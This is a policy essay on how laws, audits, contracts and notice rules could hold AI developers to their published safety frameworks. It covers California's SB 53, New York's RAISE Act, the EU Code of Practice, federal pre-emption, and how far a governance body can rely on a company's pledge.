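Since January 2026, a large developer's safety framework has had some legal force in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a framework and comply with it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless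 they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company that promised external testing, changes its framework from saying that an outside laboratory "will" test every model to saying that it "may". Before SB 53, Larkfield could have made this change without telling anyone. Now, if the change is material, it has to publish the new text and a reason. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so Larkfield's own lawyers will be the first to decide whether the change qualifies.

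The timing is also weak because the 30 days seem to run from the change. Larkfield could arguably edit the rule on the 1st of the month, release an untested model on the 10th and publish its reasons on the 30th. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model.

The fine is small for companies of this size. Gallagher compares the maximum of $1 million per violation with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The penalty goes beyond the fine, though. If California's attorney general showed that a company had broken its own safety rules, the company would find that much harder to dismiss than a watchdog group's complaint.

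SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This protection may be more useful than the fine, because only an insider could have said, for example, whether Google ran its extra tests on Deep Think before the launch.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The announced maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

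The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains its rules on revisions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. According to Zhu, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the biggest companies, that maximum fine is hundreds or thousands of times larger than California's.

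The EU's "how and why" rule requires a little more than California's justification rule. But a company could probably satisfy either with a vague line about adjusting its review schedule, like the one in Microsoft's changelog.

### Federal pre-emption

The federal government could still undo the state laws. In December 2025, the president ordered officials to identify state AI policies to challenge, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but a court can strike them down and Congress can override them.

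Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills that would override state laws. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

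Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. For now, SB 53 appears safe from Congress, though not necessarily from the courts.

Pre-emption could strengthen or weaken safety commitments, depending on what replaces the state laws. A federal power to block a dangerous model would be worth far more than California's publication requirements. But Gallagher notes that the White House's March 2026 recommendations called for overriding state laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks.

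### When binding a promise makes it smaller

Anthropic supported SB 53 and published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, in order to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore requires Anthropic to follow only the vaguer document, and the company can still drop the more detailed one.

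A company that can edit a promise whenever it likes risks little by promising a lot. Once a prosecutor can enforce the promise, the company's lawyers will want to promise only what they are sure it can deliver. The smaller promise may still protect people just as well. Suppose a company voluntarily promises 60 days of outside testing before each release but has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping its word. If no testing happens when it breaks the promise, the promise yields 18 days of testing on average. A legally binding promise of 20 days, with a 95 per cent chance of being kept, yields 19.

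That comparison doesn't help Anthropic's document if, as Gallagher says, its safeguards aren't binding at all, because even a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing yields nothing. SB 53 permits non-binding safeguards because it leaves the standards to the company. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The two-document arrangement also has some advantages. In its compliance document, Anthropic promises a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of any material update, slightly more than the law requires. Zhu also found that when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document. Zhu counts that as a weakening, and Anthropic's announcement didn't connect the two documents. But a promise may gain some force when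 it moves from a voluntary policy to a legally binding one, depending on how much of its wording is kept.

SB 53 may also give the voluntary policy some legal force, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. The attorney general might have a case if Anthropic told the public it was following its scaling policy while ignoring it, but probably not if Anthropic openly dropped a rule.

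Gallagher describes Dean Ball's argument that the law's flexibility may be a strength. Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for legislators to pick the right safety measures, so technologists should lead. His argument has considerable merit, because a law is even harder to update than a company's policy when a test goes out of date.

Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want the companies to write them either. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to find ways to achieve them. Nobody has built such a body yet, and building one would probably take years.

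In the meantime, a government can leave the content of a framework flexible but set strict rules for how the company changes it. A rule requiring companies to tell people when they weaken a framework still works after the current tests are out of date.

### Listing changes and giving notice

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires companies to justify changes, but this hasn't obviously made them more open yet. By Zhu's strict count, companies failed to clearly announce 60 per cent of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five after. That is too few revisions to show that the law made no difference.

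A full list of changes would take little work to produce, because the company's lawyers already know what they changed. A marked-up copy of the document provides most of that list. When Anthropic made a small revision in April 2026, its marked-up copy showed all five of the material changes that Zhu found, while its written summaries left out two. However, Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, which dropped the pause commitment. That is a good argument for making marked-up copies compulsory.

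A company could still bury an important change among many punctuation fixes, so Zhu wants the list to show whether each change strengthens or weakens the pledge. Auditors need the list too. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current text will accept every past weakening as normal.

A list lets people see that a commitment has been weakened, but they would need a notice period to have time to object. Suppose a company could strengthen its framework at once but had to give 30 days' notice before weakening it. After Anthropic narrowed its security footnote on 14 May 2025, the old wording would have applied until 13 June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, so it would have had to meet the original standard, give notice earlier or delay the launch by about three weeks.

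Companies would dislike a notice rule, sometimes with good reason, because they would have to keep running a useless test for another month. That seems acceptable, though a regulator could waive the wait in an emergency. The more serious risk is that companies would respond by writing vaguer frameworks, so a notice rule works best alongside some minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

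### Rules for auditors

The accord doesn't say who counts as an outside auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls and asking it to check a small part of them.

The accord's signers gave themselves four weeks to hire their auditors, but it isn't clear that enough qualified auditors exist. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give a "nascent industry" time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*). Legislators then removed the requirement. Illinois has passed a law that requires an audit, but Bramwell (2026) notes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes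 doesn't exist yet.

The industry is trying to catch up. Desai mentions a new service from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC that combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That could be useful to a business buying an AI agent. But being good at testing internal controls doesn't qualify an accountant to check whether an unreleased model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

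Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside checks on auditors' work. As the article discloses, Desai also runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor also asks for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Rules would probably do that, but they would also protect established auditors from cheaper competitors, some of whom might do good work.

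A government can sort these proposals by asking which would still help if a university laboratory or a public institute did the audit. Disclosing conflicts of interest and stating what the auditor didn't examine would both still help. A compulsory accreditation that today's audit firms already hold might help those firms more than the public, and could exclude the researchers who know most about dangerous models.

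The accord most urgently needs rules that bar people from auditing controls they helped design and that give the task force the auditor's findings at the same time as the company's board. It would also help to require a company that dismisses its auditor to explain why. The task force could ask for all of this in January, before the first audits are finished and anyone has an embarrassing result to hide.

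Even a good auditor can't make up for a standard that requires little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance document, because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy. Auditors should therefore also report what the standard leaves out.

### Expiry dates and contracts

An expiry date forces a company to decide in public whether it still believes in a promise. Expiry dates suit details written in a hurry, such as which test to use, because a bad detail disappears unless somebody defends it. They suit the main protection much less well, because a company could drop its pause commitment just by letting the date pass. Without an expiry date, the company has to announce that it is dropping the commitment or be caught removing it.

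Contract terms are harder for a supplier to escape than its own policies. A city that buys an AI service could require 60 days' notice before the supplier weakens its safety framework, and keep the right to cancel the contract. Most suppliers would worry more about losing a $50 million contract than about a $1 million fine.

Safety terms in government contracts only work when the government wants them, and the Pentagon didn't in its dispute with Anthropic. State law may not fill that gap, because California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A government that writes safety terms into its contracts should publish them, so that people can object if a later administration removes them.

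### Governments change course too

A company may fail to keep a safety promise because a government asked it not to. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models before release to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities. It had dropped the request by 11 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of a Telegraph report. If a company had promised Britain early access, it could not have satisfied both governments while the request stood, and an outsider scoring its promises might have blamed the company.

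The October reversal allowed more testing, so reversals aren't always bad for safety. But an AI company can't easily plan around a government that reverses policy this often. Trump's June order revived a kind of safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier.

Laws can be delayed as well. Colorado passed an AI Act in May 2024 to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on the improvements, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

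Colorado's experience is a warning for anybody who plans to accept a hurried pledge and fix it later. People who dislike the current text and people who want a better one can often agree only to delay. In Colorado, the delay left people without protection because the law had not yet taken effect. If a rough pledge is already in force while the talks continue, a delay at least leaves it in place.

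Still, Colorado's legislators had to vote in public to change the date. A governance body can hold itself to the same standard by announcing in advance how it will respond if companies miss their dates. The White House task force, for example, could promise to publish a list on 1 February 2027 of which signers have met each commitment. It then couldn't excuse a company quietly without breaking that promise.

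### How much to rely on a pledge

A governance body relies on a pledge when it gives something up in response, for example by withdrawing a bill, cancelling an inspection or giving the matter lower priority. It should make only concessions it can reverse about as quickly as the company can drop the pledge.

| Stage | What has happened | What the body can reasonably give up |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Companies have signed a text | Nothing |
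| Scheduled | Each promise has a date and somebody responsible for it | Nothing yet, but it can plan its own checks around the dates |
| In place | The company has published its rules, and outsiders have saved a copy | Requests for information that the company now publishes |
| Checked | An independent auditor has reported, and the body has seen the findings | Some routine inspections, for a year at a time |
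| Tested | The company has kept the promise when doing so was expensive | More inspections, until its leaders or its finances change |
| Enforceable | A law or a contract lets somebody outside the company act on a breach | Overlapping rules, provided it watches for amendments |

A pledge can move down the table as well as up. If the company weakens the pledge's wording without disclosing the change, the governance body should go back to treating it as only an announcement.

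As of early December 2026, the accord is at the second stage, and parts of it could reach the third by the end of January. Even then, the chance that a signer would delay a release because of a bad audit might be only about one in three, so Congress shouldn't shelve a bill because of the accord. Companies can quickly rewrite their roadmaps, and an abandoned bill may take years to come back.
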